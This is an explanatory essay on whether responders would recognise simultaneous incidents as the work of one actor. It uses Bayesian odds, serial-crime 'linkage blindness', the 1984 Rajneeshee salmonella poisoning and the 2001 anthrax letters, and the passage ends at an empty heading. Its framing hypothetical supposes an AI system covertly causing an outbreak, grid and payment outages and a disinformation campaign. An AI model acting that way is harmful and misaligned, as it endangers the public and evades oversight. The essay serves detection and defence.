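# Would responders recognize simultaneous incidents as the work of one AI?

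## What it takes to connect separate incidents

Linking incidents means working out whether separate harmful events have the same cause. Detectives do this with burglaries and murders, epidemiologists with cases of food poisoning, and security analysts with computer break-ins. In each field, the events are similar and people with the same training examine all of them. Events of different kinds are harder to link because no single profession has all the evidence.

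Suppose an unusual disease appears in several cities, parts of the power and payment networks fail, and thousands of false accounts spread stories meant to turn people against their government, all within one week. One AI system is responsible for all of these incidents, but at first nobody knows that.

Emergency doctors and hospital laboratories would see the outbreak first and report it to health departments. They are trained to identify the pathogen, find out how patients caught it and stop it from spreading. Because most outbreaks are natural, they consider a deliberate release only later. The companies that run the networks would see the outages. Their engineers try to restore service and usually look for a fault before they look for an intruder, and a cyber agency tends to join once there are signs of one. Social media platforms would notice the campaigns of false accounts, as would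 intelligence services where a foreign state may be involved. Their analysts do ask from the start whether the accounts are genuine and who runs them. But nobody in any of these organizations is ordinarily responsible for asking whether the outbreak, the outages and the campaigns are connected.

### Linking, attribution and three explanations

Linking incidents is separate from attribution, which means naming the actor responsible. The University of Leicester's *Tackling prolific serial offenders through crime linkage* (2024) defines crime linkage as "the decision that two or more crimes are the work of the same individual", and detectives can make that decision without knowing who the individual is. An agency can also correctly name the actor behind one incident without noticing that the same actor was behind another.

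PPD-41, the White House's 2016 directive on cyber incidents, lists "providing attribution" and "linking related incidents" as separate items under threat response. The FBI was to lead that work, according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*. In Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41*, an official compares the division of work to the response to an arson, with threat response as the police and asset response, under the Department of Homeland Security, as the firefighters. The directive applied only to cyber incidents, so a health department dealing with a strange outbreak would not have been covered.

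A cluster of incidents has three possible explanations. The incidents may have independent causes and fall close together in time by coincidence. They may share a cause without anyone directing them. For example, one vendor's faulty update can stop hospitals and banks on the same morning, and a flood can foul the drinking water, cut the power and start rumours. Finally, one actor, human or AI, may be coordinating them toward its own ends. People quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) raised all three possibilities for the US outages of November 2026.

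Evidence that incidents are connected does not by itself show that somebody arranged them, because they can share a cause that involves no actor. This possibility is easy to overlook when people argue about whether something is "just a coincidence". An analyst who traces two outages to the same faulty update, for example, has linked them correctly even though there is no culprit. Responders can make a missed link, which means treating incidents as separate when they have one cause, or a false link, which means treating unconnected incidents as connected.

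### How much the evidence is worth

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a suspicion in the light of evidence. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. In symbols, for hypotheses A and B and evidence E,

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E|A) / P(E|B)

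where P(E|A) is the probability of seeing E if A is true.

If one coin in a thousand has heads on both sides and the rest are fair, the odds that a randomly chosen coin is two-headed are 1:999. Five heads in a row are 32 times more probable with a two-headed coin than with a fair one, which raises the odds to about 1:31, so the run is probably luck. After ten heads, the ratio is 1,024 and the odds are about even. Any particular mixed sequence of ten heads and tails is as improbable with a fair coin as ten heads in a row, but nobody who sees one suspects the coin. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001) argued in *Randomness and Coincidences* that people's intuitions about coincidence make sense because they depend mainly on the evidence an observation gives about the process behind it, and little on improbability alone.

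The same calculation works for the three strands, using numbers that are all invented. It compares the hypothesis that the strands have separate causes with the hypothesis that one hostile actor is behind all three. The prior odds on the hostile actor in any given week are 1 to 100,000.

| Evidence | Probability with separate causes | Probability with one hostile actor | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of one actor |
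| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outbreak alone | 0.02 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.04% |
| Major outage alone | 0.10 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.008% |
| Detected campaign alone | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.0016% |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.512 | 512 | about 0.5% |
| All three and a shared trace | | | 512,000 | about 84% |

Each group of responders could miss the hostile actor without being careless. A health official who applied the rule to the outbreak alone would estimate the probability of a hostile actor at about 1 in 2,500, and would be right to keep treating the outbreak as natural. The cyber agency would get 1 in 12,500. The analysts who found the campaign would get about 1 in 62,500, because campaigns turn up in half of all weeks anyway, so another one is only weak evidence of a hostile actor.

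Responders gain little by pooling their evidence, which may be surprising. With all three strands combined, the probability that one actor did everything is still only about 0.5%. That is far too low to accuse anyone, though it may be enough to justify a cheap precaution. A shared trace raises the probability much more. This is a specific piece of evidence that appears in two incidents, such as the same account, payment, server or strain. For example, the account that rented a server used in the outages might also have paid for the campaign's advertisements. If such a match is 1,000 times more probable when one actor did everything, the odds of a single actor rise from about 1 to 200 to about 5 to 1.

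Investigators can't recognize this kind of trace from either case alone. The account number appears in both the cyber agency's file and the platform's, but in each it is one detail among thousands. Somebody has to compare the files, and a 0.5% or 0.008% suspicion may not seem like much reason to do so.

The 84% also needs a caveat, because the calculation considered only two hypotheses. The payment connects the outages with the campaign but not with the outbreak. A third hypothesis is therefore that one actor was behind the outages and the campaign, while the outbreak was natural. An actor who breaks into networks and spreads propaganda is much more ordinary than one who also releases a disease, so this hypothesis might start with prior odds of 1 to 1,000. Its likelihood ratio is 8 × 1.6 × 1,000, or 12,800. When all three hypotheses are included, the probability is about 68% for one actor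 behind two strands, about 27% for one actor behind all three, and about 5% for separate causes. The trace has established a link, but the two-strand hypothesis is now the most probable, even though one actor is in fact behind all three. Investigators would need a trace that leads to the outbreak to connect it with the other two.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. Odds of 1 to 100,000 a week amount to one such attack in about 1,900 years. Somebody who thinks capable AI systems make it more like one in 19 years would start at 1 to 1,000 and reach 34% from the three strands alone, without any trace. Two competent analysts could therefore read the same reports, agree on every likelihood ratio and still reach very different probabilities, and more reports of the same general kind would not quickly resolve the disagreement.

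### Why the multiplication overstates the case

Multiplying 40 by 8 by 1.6 is valid only if, under each hypothesis, the presence of one strand doesn't change the probability of the others. Outbreaks and rumours plainly fail this condition. People frightened by a disease spread stories about where it came from, and propagandists who had nothing to do with the disease exploit it. If the probability of a detected campaign is 0.8 in any week with an outbreak, whoever caused the outbreak, the campaign's likelihood ratio drops from 1.6 to 1 and it adds no evidence. Outages may also depend on the outbreak, since sick engineers make fewer repairs. If the probability of a major outage during an outbreak is 0.2, the outage's ratio falls from 8 to 4. The combined ratio then falls from 512 to 160, and even with the shared trace, the probability falls from 84% to about 62%.

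Dependence can also strengthen the case for a hostile actor, because an actor who has carried out two parts of a plan probably has a better than 0.8 chance of carrying out the third. But the probability of all three strands under one actor cannot exceed 0.8, which is 1.6 times the 0.512 in the table. Under separate causes, it can rise from 0.001 to as much as 0.02, a factor of 20. With these numbers, ignoring dependence is much more likely to exaggerate the case for a hostile actor than to understate it.

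A shared cause without an actor is an extreme case of dependence, and its prior probability is usually much higher than that of a hostile actor. Suppose some common condition has prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and makes the three strands together only 20 times more probable than separate causes do. Its posterior odds are then 1 to 50, about four times those of the hostile actor in the table. A shared trace may not distinguish the two explanations, either. If both incidents involve the same cloud provider, the match is about as probable under a fault at the provider as under an attack. If thousands of organisations use that provider, the match would also occur often between unrelated incidents. A shared trace justifies the ratio of 1,000 only if the trace is rare.

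The number of events people are watching also matters. The statisticians Diaconis and Mosteller (1989) attributed most coincidences without an apparent cause to four things: hidden causes, the psychology of memory and perception, the habit of counting near matches as matches, and what they called the law of truly large numbers. That law holds that with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen. Gwern's essay *Origin of ‘Littlewood’s Law of Miracles’* reproduces their arithmetic. If a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a country of 250 million people will have 250 a day and close to 100,000 a year.

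National agencies are in a similar position. An agency might watch twenty kinds of trouble, such as outbreaks, outages, train crashes and bank runs, each with an independent 1 in 20 chance of occurring in a given week. Three kinds named in advance would coincide about once in 150 years, but there are 1,140 ways to choose three kinds from twenty. Plus' *What a coincidence* gives the general rule that with N possible coincidences, each of probability p in a week, the expected number is N times p. In this example that is 0.14 a week, or about seven sets of three a year. They would fall in only about four weeks, because a week with four kinds of trouble contains four such sets. In each of those weeks, someone could correctly say that the odds against that particular combination were 8,000 to 1.

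The same problem affects the hostile-actor column of the table, where it is less obvious. The three figures of 0.8 rest on the assumption that a hostile actor would choose exactly an outbreak, outages and a campaign. That is fair if someone wrote the scenario down beforehand. If someone wrote it after seeing the week's news, the calculation has to allow for other plans the actor might equally have followed. With, say, ten quite different plans in all, the ratio falls from 512 to about 52.

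Courts have had to decide whether separate incidents were the work of one person. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, an intensive care nurse in Maryland. She had been the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five over a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of this happening by chance was about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures placed her at the scene but did not connect her with any criminal act.

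The figure of one in 100 trillion measures only how probable the deaths were if chance alone was at work. It doesn't measure how probable they were under other explanations, such as some unmeasured difference in the patients or the shifts, or how probable those explanations were to begin with. Murder by a nurse is very rare. Green and colleagues put proven cases among healthcare professionals at perhaps a dozen a year worldwide, out of many millions of people. They also mention a California couple who won two lotteries in one day, at odds one estimate put at 26 trillion to 1, without anyone seriously concluding that the lotteries were rigged.

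Their report makes another point that also applies to outbreaks and outages. In most murder inquiries, investigators know that someone committed a murder and need to find out who. With a cluster of hospital deaths, they do not know whether there was a crime at all. Responders to an unexplained fever or a dead server are in the same position, so they can move from "these belong together" to "someone did this" without establishing that anyone did anything. The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk received a life sentence because of a false link of this kind. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) recounts that police arrested her in 2001 and that she was not declared innocent until 2010.

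### Linkage blindness

Police can also make the opposite mistake and fail to connect crimes committed by the same person. Steven Egger, an American criminologist, called this "linkage blindness". In July 1974, detectives from the King County Sheriff's office began investigating the disappearance of two young women from Lake Sammamish State Park in Washington State. A string of six disappearances and killings had begun that January across Oregon and Washington, before any agency in the area firmly connected them. The killer was Ted Bundy. In *Working Definition of Serial Murder and the Reduction of Linkage Blindness*, Egger (1984) partly blamed the extent of serial murder on police forces sharing almost no information about unsolved killings.

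Writers have used the term "linkage blindness" in two senses. *Computerized Crime Linkage Systems* (Bennell, Snook and colleagues, 2012) uses it to mean the absence of communication between agencies that might be investigating related cases. *Serial Murder* (Egger, 1990) uses it to mean the failure of the police to link the murders, whatever the reason. The distinction matters because better communication addresses only one possible cause of that failure. Even when all the files reach the same person, that person may still not see the connection.

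The remedies were mostly meant to improve communication between investigators. Officers already used a national computer system, the National Crime Information Center, to look up wanted persons and stolen property. But it was not set up for sharing leads on unsolved crimes, as Egger explained in a 1996 passage reprinted in *Criminal Justice Quote* (Fisher, 2013). Homicide detectives in different places compared notes informally, if at all. In *Serial Murderers*, Egger (1990) proposed an information clearinghouse, task forces and a central investigative network, among other things. The FBI had already started its Violent Criminal Apprehension Program, ViCAP, in 1985, with a database of violent crimes from across the country. Canada's police later developed ViCLAS, which several other countries adopted. An investigator fills in a long booklet about the crime, a trained analyst searches the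 database for crimes with similar and distinctive features, and the investigators concerned then confirm or rule out each possible link.

These systems depend on people submitting their cases and describing the same case in the same way. Fisher says that many American police departments do not submit theirs. In a test reported by Bennell and colleagues, ten Canadian officers coded the same complete case file for ViCLAS. Across 106 items, they agreed on what was present only 31% of the time on average, and they reached the usual scientific standard of 80% on just 11 items. The reviewers concede that laboratory exercises like this one may not show how carefully officers work on a live case. But even after more than 25 years of ViCAP, they found no large-scale data on how many true links any of the systems had produced.

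In an experiment that Bennell and colleagues describe, detectives had difficulty linking crimes even with all the case descriptions in front of them. The 32 British detectives read about twelve sexual attacks by four known offenders, who had each committed three, and tried to say which attacks belonged together. The most common score was three correct links out of a possible twelve. Three detectives got the highest score, eight, and one found no links. None of them had formal training in linkage analysis, and nobody had tested analysts who did, so the result doesn't show how well specialists would do. It is evidence against the idea that experienced investigators will see a pattern once they have the data.

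A later experiment with pairs of burglaries gives some idea of what went wrong. University students did better than police professionals, and a statistical model tended to do better than either. The participants relied on details of method that seemed telling but were poor guides to whether the same burglar was responsible. Their accuracy improved when the researchers told them that two burglaries close together are more likely to be the work of the same burglar, which the researchers knew from cases the police had already solved. Analysts have no comparable set of solved cases in which one actor caused an outbreak, a power failure and a propaganda campaign, so they would have to guess which similarities to trust.

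## Oregon, 1984: a poisoning and a plan to win an election

In 1981 the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru, bought a large ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, and began to build a city there called Rajneeshpuram. They soon clashed with their neighbours, mostly over land use. The county commission helped decide what they could build, and voters were to elect commissioners on 6 November 1984. To win that election, some of the commune's leaders brought in thousands of homeless people to vote and tested a way of making other voters too sick to reach the polls.

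*A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (Török, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997) reports 751 cases of illness from the test, in and around a town of about 10,500 people. Health officials dealt with the patients, while county officials dealt with the new voters. More than a year passed before anyone could prove that the same people were behind both the illnesses and the new voters.

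### The outbreak

On 17 September 1984, the local health department began to hear from people with stomach illness who had eaten at one of two restaurants in The Dalles, the county seat. Four days later, the state laboratory found *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, in a patient's sample. The department had reported only eight samples containing it from 1980 to 1983.

By then a second, much larger wave had begun. Of the 674 patients with a known date of first symptoms, 88 fell ill between 9 and 18 September and 586 between 19 September and 10 October. At least 45 people went to hospital, and nobody died. Many patients mentioned salad bars, so on 25 September the department had the restaurants close every salad bar in town. The state called in the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) the same day. New cases then fell abruptly.

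Ten of the town's 38 restaurants were definitely affected. Eight of these had salad bars, compared with three of the other 28. That explained how the bacteria reached customers, but not how the salads were contaminated. The suspected foods also differed between restaurants. At one, they were macaroni, potato, bean and pea salads in the first wave and blue cheese dressing in the second. At two others, lettuce was the most strongly suspected.

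### The search for a source

The investigators considered the usual explanations. Contaminated water seemed unlikely because two separate systems served the town, restaurants with no cases used the same water as restaurants with many, and tests of the tap water found nothing. A contaminated ingredient also seemed unlikely. Török and colleagues had supplier records for eight of the ten restaurants, and no supplier had sold any one food to more than four of them. The two restaurants in the first wave had no supplier in common. Salad bars that were too warm could have let the bacteria multiply, but could not have introduced them.

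Laboratory work ruled out a coincidence of unrelated outbreaks. The outbreak strain had a biochemical trait found in only about 2% of comparable salmonella, and all 52 samples chosen for genetic profiling gave the same result. The investigators had therefore correctly linked the ten restaurants by their shared strain, without knowing who or what had caused the contamination.

That left the food handlers as a possible source. On 18 January 1985, CDC investigators sent their preliminary findings to the state epidemiologist in a letter that an Oregon congressman soon placed in the Congressional Record. They reported that at most of the restaurants some workers had fallen ill before the customers were exposed, which suggested that workers might have contaminated the salads. They could not explain how the workers had become infected, and they wrote that there was "no epidemiologic evidence to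 suggest deliberate contamination of foods".

The evidence fitted badly with the explanation that restaurant workers had contaminated the food. Two of the affected restaurants had served 20 private banquets during the outbreak, with salads from the same kitchens, and no guest fell ill unless they had also eaten at a restaurant. The CDC letter offered the innocent reason that the banquet salad bars had fewer dishes and stood out for less time. But the workers looked more like victims than sources. Among those who ate from their own restaurant's salad bar, 54% became ill or tested positive, compared with 30% of those who did not. New cases had also been falling for several days before the authorities sent infected workers home.

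### Nine reasons to rule out sabotage

Török and colleagues had considered sabotage early on, and they give an unusually frank list of nine reasons for rejecting it.

Two of the reasons were about how often outbreaks are deliberate and how often they go unexplained. The investigators knew of only two earlier reports of anyone deliberately infecting food, neither apparently political. Even thorough investigations sometimes fail to find a source, so their own failure to find one was no sign of a crime. Both points were fair reasons to give deliberate contamination a low prior probability.

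Three more reasons to doubt that the poisoning was deliberate were based on missing evidence. Nobody had claimed responsibility or made demands, the police saw no pattern in the few suspicious events that people reported, and no restaurant had an employee with an obvious grudge. This evidence was weaker than it seemed, because a poisoner who wants voters to stay at home without knowing why has no reason to make a public statement. Silence was therefore to be expected after this kind of attack as well as after an accident.

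The timing seemed to count against sabotage too. A saboteur would have had to contaminate the salads repeatedly over several weeks, and the investigators thought one would strike once rather than risk coming back. A few workers had also become ill before any known customer was exposed at their restaurants. As for motive, the investigators knew that people in The Dalles were worried about election fraud. But the outbreak came in September and October, before the November vote, and it didn't occur to them that it might be a rehearsal.

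Their remaining reason is the hardest to defend. They preferred more complicated explanations because each part of them had occurred in other outbreaks. Infected cooks and badly chilled salads are ordinary, but it was very improbable that such problems would occur at about ten restaurants in The Dalles within a few weeks, with the same uncommon strain and no known contact between the first workers to fall ill and the restaurants already affected.

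### What other officials knew

On 29 August, eleven days before the first recorded cases, the three county commissioners had inspected the ranch. While they waited for someone to change a flat tyre, a woman from the commune's medical laboratory brought them water. Two of them, William Hulse and Ray Matthew, became violently ill. The third, whom the others considered sympathetic to the commune, did not. Hulse went to hospital and later publicly accused the group of poisoning him, and a commune spokesperson called the accusation hysterical, according to *Rajneeshee leaders take revenge on The Dalles with poison, homeless*, part of a 2011 series in The Oregonian. The two men would not have appeared in the outbreak figures, because Török and colleagues counted only illnesses from 9 September onwards and concentrated on restaurants.

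The other half of the plan was to register homeless people to vote, and buses carrying them began arriving in early September. The county clerk, Sue Proffitt, stopped registering voters on 10 October, and new voters then had to answer questions about whether they meant to stay in Oregon. Many could not register. Oregon Daily Emerald (1984) reported that only 2,350 of the original 4,000 were still at the commune by 19 November. Proffitt told Taipei Times (2001) that she was among the people who had fallen ill.

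The outbreak and the registration drive make more sense together. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, estimate that even with every newcomer registered, the commune would have had about 5,500 votes against 14,000. For the commune to win, more than 8,500 opponents would have had to stay at home, over eleven times the number of recorded cases. An election official who considered only the newcomers could therefore think the scheme was bound to lose, and a health official could see no motive for the outbreak without connecting it to the election.

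In January 1985 a fire broke out at the county planning office, which handled the land-use disputes. Ma Anand Sheela, the guru's secretary, later went to prison for crimes that included setting the fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Neighbors Still Haunted 10 Years After Fall of Commune*.

### Weaver's accusation

Jim Weaver, a congressman from another part of Oregon, used the health investigators' figures in a speech on 28 February 1985, which Weaver (1985) published as *The town that was poisoned*. He asked how workers at so many restaurants could have become infected at about the same time, and why the banquet guests had escaped. He also used information from outside the health inquiry. Hulse had described the glass of water to a subcommittee that Weaver chaired. Sheela had told a newspaper during the outbreak that the county "deserves to be taken over", and the commune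 had a well-equipped medical laboratory. Weaver conceded that he had no direct evidence, but concluded that someone had poisoned the town and asked for a police investigation.

He was right about the poisoning, though his method could easily have produced a false link. He linked an unexplained outbreak to an unpopular religious minority that had a laboratory and a record of threats, but an innocent commune might also have fit that description. He also got some facts wrong, telling the House that The Dalles had had no reported salmonella cases since 1978, when the health department had reported 16 between 1980 and 1983.

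The reception was hostile. In *Has Any American City Ever Faced Biological Warfare?*, Beres recounts Weaver's memories of being called a bigot and of students spitting on him at the University of Oregon. A leading salmonella expert had told him privately that there must be "a madman loose down there", but refused to repeat it in public. The Oregonian's series describes residents whispering about the Rajneeshees during the outbreak, though they had no proof. Turner and colleagues therefore can't be quite right that no suspicion fell on the commune for months before the speech.

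### The vial

The proof came after the commune fell apart. In September 1985 Sheela left the country, and Rajneesh publicly denounced her and Ma Anand Puja, the nurse who ran the commune's medical services. Members began talking to investigators. On 2 October, during a law enforcement search, an official from the state's public health laboratory found an open vial of *Salmonella* Typhimurium in the commune's clinic. Purchase records showed that the clinic had obtained it before the outbreak. Over the following months, the strain in the vial matched the outbreak strain in every test that laboratories ran.

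The search took place 380 days after the first complaints reached the health department and seven months after Weaver's speech. Prosecutors obtained indictments against two members in March 1986. Both pleaded guilty in April, and in July a court sentenced them to four and a half years in prison.

The matching strain was strong evidence but might not have settled the matter alone. It was a standard laboratory strain, sold commercially, and Török and colleagues had also found it, or a strain they could not distinguish from it, in two other Oregon outbreaks that year, one at a hospital salad bar in August and one at a Portland hotel banquet in December. Nobody ever connected either outbreak with The Dalles. Purchase records and members' testimony made the case much stronger, and the testimony also explained the motive.

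### Poor reasoning or missing evidence?

The investigators guessed how a saboteur would behave from hardly any cases, and they gave too much credit to an explanation that required many accidents at once. But the evidence that led to convictions was inside the commune. Neither the clerk nor the commissioners had it, so sharing every file in October 1984 would not have proved the case.

Sharing information might still have changed where people looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large restaurant outbreak in 10,000 is deliberate, and that a pattern like the one in The Dalles is 100 times more likely with a poisoner than without one. The odds of sabotage are then about 1 to 100, and it's reasonable to keep looking for an accidental cause, such as a careless cook. But two commissioners had also fallen ill after drinking the commune's water. If that is 20 times more likely when someone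 is poisoning people in the county, the odds become 1 to 5, or about 17%. That is too low for a conviction but high enough to justify asking the police about the commune.

The police were already involved. Health investigators had asked restaurant managers about odd incidents and resentful staff and passed on what they heard, and the FBI reviewed the local work. But these questions were about the restaurants, where the poisoners did not work. The commissioners' illness does not appear in any of the nine reasons, but the election does, so at least one part of the failure was not a lack of communication. Both senses of linkage blindness apply here.

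The health inquiry was good by the standards of its field. The investigators found the pathogen, the route of infection and the right place to intervene, and they described the limits of their evidence. Epidemiology can indicate how contamination probably happened, but it "cannot establish motive", as Török and colleagues point out. They later recommended that health officials ask the police to consider an independent investigation when a large, puzzling outbreak does not fit any established pattern. Researchers have since developed scoring methods for recognising deliberate outbreaks, but in 1984 the investigators had to rely on their own judgement.

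### What the missed link changed

The delay in making the link changed little about how the outbreak was handled. Closing the salad bars was the right decision whether the contamination was accidental or deliberate, and it may have ended the epidemic. A quicker link could not have done much about the second wave either, because that wave began two days after the first complaints, before the laboratory had identified the bacteria.

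But if officials had known the poisoning was deliberate, they would have had reason to look beyond salad bars. Members of the group had also contaminated coffee creamers and produce in at least one supermarket, and had planned to contaminate the town's water supply. The health department's other main measure, keeping infected workers at home until they tested negative, did not protect against any of this.

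The election was safe for other reasons. Proffitt's decision removed most of the extra votes, and she could make it without knowing who had poisoned the salads. According to Archives West's *Rajneesh Legal Services Corporation records, 1981-1990*, two unopposed candidates won the commission seats on a record turnout of 92%. By then the group had also given up on a larger poisoning. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the failure of the plan to register homeless voters, the difficulty of repeating the attack, and the attention of health officials, who did not know that anyone had poisoned the food deliberately.

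For the next year, the group kept its laboratory and the people who had planned the attack. HeraldNet's *Bioterror attack haunts town* reported that many residents feared the commune would poison their water, and no official finding confirmed or dismissed the danger. The planning office burned that year. In 1985 Sheela and other senior members also plotted to murder Charles Turner, the federal prosecutor for Oregon, who was investigating the commune, but they never carried out the plan.

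## The anthrax letters of 2001

In the anthrax attacks of 2001, doctors at first missed a link, as officials had in Oregon, and many people later saw another that was probably false. In September and October of that year, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that people usually catch from infected animals or from their wool and hides. Spores that enter the skin cause sores, while inhaled spores cause a much more dangerous illness. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) counts 22 cases, eleven of each form. Five people died, all from the inhaled form.

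### Nine patients, no diagnosis

The first two known letters, to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the editor of the New York Post, were postmarked 18 September. At least one more probably went to American Media, a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, Florida. By 1 October nine people were ill, according to the dates in Jernigan and colleagues' case list.

| Patient | Form | First symptoms | Laboratory diagnosis |
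| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Post employee | Skin | 22 September | 19 October |
| NBC anchor's assistant | Skin | 25 September | 12 October |
| Postal mechanic, New Jersey | Skin | 26 September | 18 October |
| Mail carrier, New Jersey | Skin | 28 September | 18 October |
| NBC intern | Skin | 28 September | 12 October |
| American Media mailroom worker, Florida | Inhaled | 28 September | 15 October |
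| Baby who had visited ABC, New York | Skin | 29 September | 15 October |
| American Media photo editor, Florida | Inhaled | 30 September | 4 October |
| CBS anchor's assistant | Skin | 1 October | 18 October |

Doctors mistook the first skin infections for spider bites or other minor complaints, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Better communication between hospitals would have helped little, because none of the files mentioned anthrax. All five New York patients had worked at or visited a national news organisation, but a doctor who suspects a spider bite has no reason to look for a shared workplace among patients.

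The photo editor, Robert Stevens, entered hospital on 2 October. A state laboratory confirmed anthrax on 4 October, and Tommy Thompson, the federal health secretary, told reporters that day that it appeared to be an isolated case. Stevens died on 5 October. It was reasonable to consider a natural source first. *Epidemiologic Responses to Anthrax Outbreaks* (Bales, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2002) reviewed the CDC's anthrax investigations from 1950 to August 2001. Of the 41 in which the bacterium had made people or animals ill, 35 were on farms or in textile mills.

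But Stevens had no known contact with animals. He had travelled through North Carolina just before he fell ill, so investigators searched there as well as in Florida, as *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax, Florida, 2001* (Maillard, Fischer and colleagues, 2002) describes. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) reports that 44 Florida samples from outside his workplace contained no anthrax. Two of the twelve samples that investigators took at his office on 5 October did, one from his keyboard and one from his mailbox. Colleagues remembered him holding a sheet of stationery with white powder on it over that keyboard on 19 September.

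A doctor had meanwhile reported a second patient, who delivered mail in the same building. Their shared employer was enough to link the two men, and two cases of such a rare disease in one office made an accident hard to believe. The police already knew about the first case. *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement* gives three reasons for their early involvement: the disease was rare, it was a known potential weapon, and people were watching for another attack after 11 September. The last reason made officials quicker to suspect a crime, and their suspicion was correct regardless of who committed it.

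The letters then connected Florida with New York and Washington. The FBI recovered the letter to Brokaw on 12 October, and a Senate employee opened one to Tom Daschle, the majority leader, on 15 October. The letter to the New York Post turned up on 19 October. A fourth, to Senator Patrick Leahy, lay undiscovered in impounded mail until 16 November. Laboratories could not distinguish the bacteria in the four envelopes from those in the patients or the contaminated buildings.

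This match was more informative than the one in Oregon, where the poisoners had used a commercially available strain. The strain in the letters, called Ames, had turned up in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981, and the FBI could identify only 18 laboratories that held it.

The first nine patients all had symptoms before anyone diagnosed Stevens, so linking the cases sooner could not have prevented their infections. It might have helped with the second set of letters, which the sender posted between 6 and 9 October. A correct diagnosis in New York in late September would have given officials a week or more to warn mailrooms. Capitol Hill staff received training on suspicious envelopes after the cases in Florida and New York, and the training proved useful within days.

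### The Senate and the sorting plant

The employee in Daschle's office opened the envelope at 9.45 a.m. and saw a burst of dust. *The Public Health Response and Epidemiologic Investigation* (Hsu, Lukacs and colleagues, 2002) reports that police had a positive rapid test by 10.15 and that medical staff began handing out antibiotics at 10.30. More than 2,000 people received a three-day supply. Health officials advised 625 of them to continue for 60 days, and none developed anthrax.

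The Brentwood plant in Washington had sorted the envelope on 12 October, within minutes of the one to Leahy. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* (Dewan, Fry and colleagues, 2002) found that spores had spread throughout the mail-processing area, although both envelopes were sealed. Four workers fell ill on 16 October. A hospital in Virginia admitted the first of them with suspected anthrax late on 19 October. The authorities closed the plant and started antibiotics only after the case was confirmed on 21 October, six days after the Senate staff had received theirs. Thomas Morris died that day and Joseph Curseen the next.

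Officials were following the advice of the time, which was to give antibiotics only to people directly exposed to a contaminated envelope. Nobody had published an account of anthrax sent by post, and experts thought settled spores were unlikely to rise into the air again. Investigators first traced the Daschle letter back through Congress's own mail system. New recommendations to trace an envelope all the way to its origin came only after the Brentwood cases.

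By 18 October, however, there was evidence that sealed envelopes were dangerous. That day, laboratory tests identified skin anthrax in the New Jersey mechanic and mail carrier, both ill since September. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002) reports that the Trenton sorting plant closed after a postal worker's case was confirmed. Both Washington letters had passed through Trenton on their way to Brentwood, which stayed open for three more days. In Florida, health officials had offered antibiotics to 32 postal workers as early as 12 October.

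The New Jersey cases known by then were the milder skin form of anthrax, which may have made them less alarming. But anyone who compared them with the route of the Daschle letter had grounds to treat Brentwood as contaminated. Antibiotics given on 15 October would have reached the four men a day before their first symptoms. By 18 October they were already ill. A warning then might have sent them to hospital sooner, but nobody can say whether it would have saved Morris and Curseen.

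Nothing in the CDC papers suggests that suspicion of a foreign attacker caused this delay. The antibiotics were the same whoever had sent the letters, and officials needed to know where the envelopes had been. But the criminal inquiry may have hindered the health response. Jernigan and colleagues note, as a limitation of their work, that some information may not have reached health investigators because the authorities were protecting it for a prosecution.

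### Al-Qaeda and Iraq

The sender encouraged people to connect the letters with 11 September. All four recovered letters had "09-11-01" at the top and ended with "Death to America", "Death to Israel" and "Allah is great". The 9/11 Commission reported that al-Qaeda was also trying to develop biological weapons in 2001.

The case against Iraq relied on claims about the powder. Peter Jahrling, an army scientist, said publicly in late 2001 that someone had "weaponized" the spores, which would have suggested a state programme. In late October, ABC News reported that tests had found an additive it associated with Iraq's weapons, and the White House denied the report. Jahrling's claim came from an early test that detected silicon. Later work found the silicon inside the spores, where it can occur naturally, rather than on the surface, where an additive would be. In 2008 he withdrew the claim and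 called it "an honest mistake".

In November 2001 the FBI profiled the sender as a solitary man with some scientific background, but it also investigated al-Qaeda and states with biological weapons programmes. In one lead that seemed promising, a witness said that a worker who had resigned from the New Jersey sorting plant shortly before the mailings belonged to an al-Qaeda anthrax laboratory in the United States. In another, a foreign-born scientist's articles had turned up in an al-Qaeda training camp. The FBI eventually ruled out both people. After interviews on six continents, it had found no link between al-Qaeda and the letters, and no sign that the group's members had access to anthrax of that type and quality.

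These interviews and searches are the best-documented effects of the foreign theory. The letters were also used in the public argument for war with Iraq. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, reminded the UN Security Council that less than a teaspoon of dry anthrax in an envelope had shut down the Senate. He did not say that Iraq had sent the envelope. Any claim that the letters made Congress or the public more willing to go to war is conjecture, because the attacks of 11 September had already made people afraid of what might come next.

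### Why the timing was weak evidence

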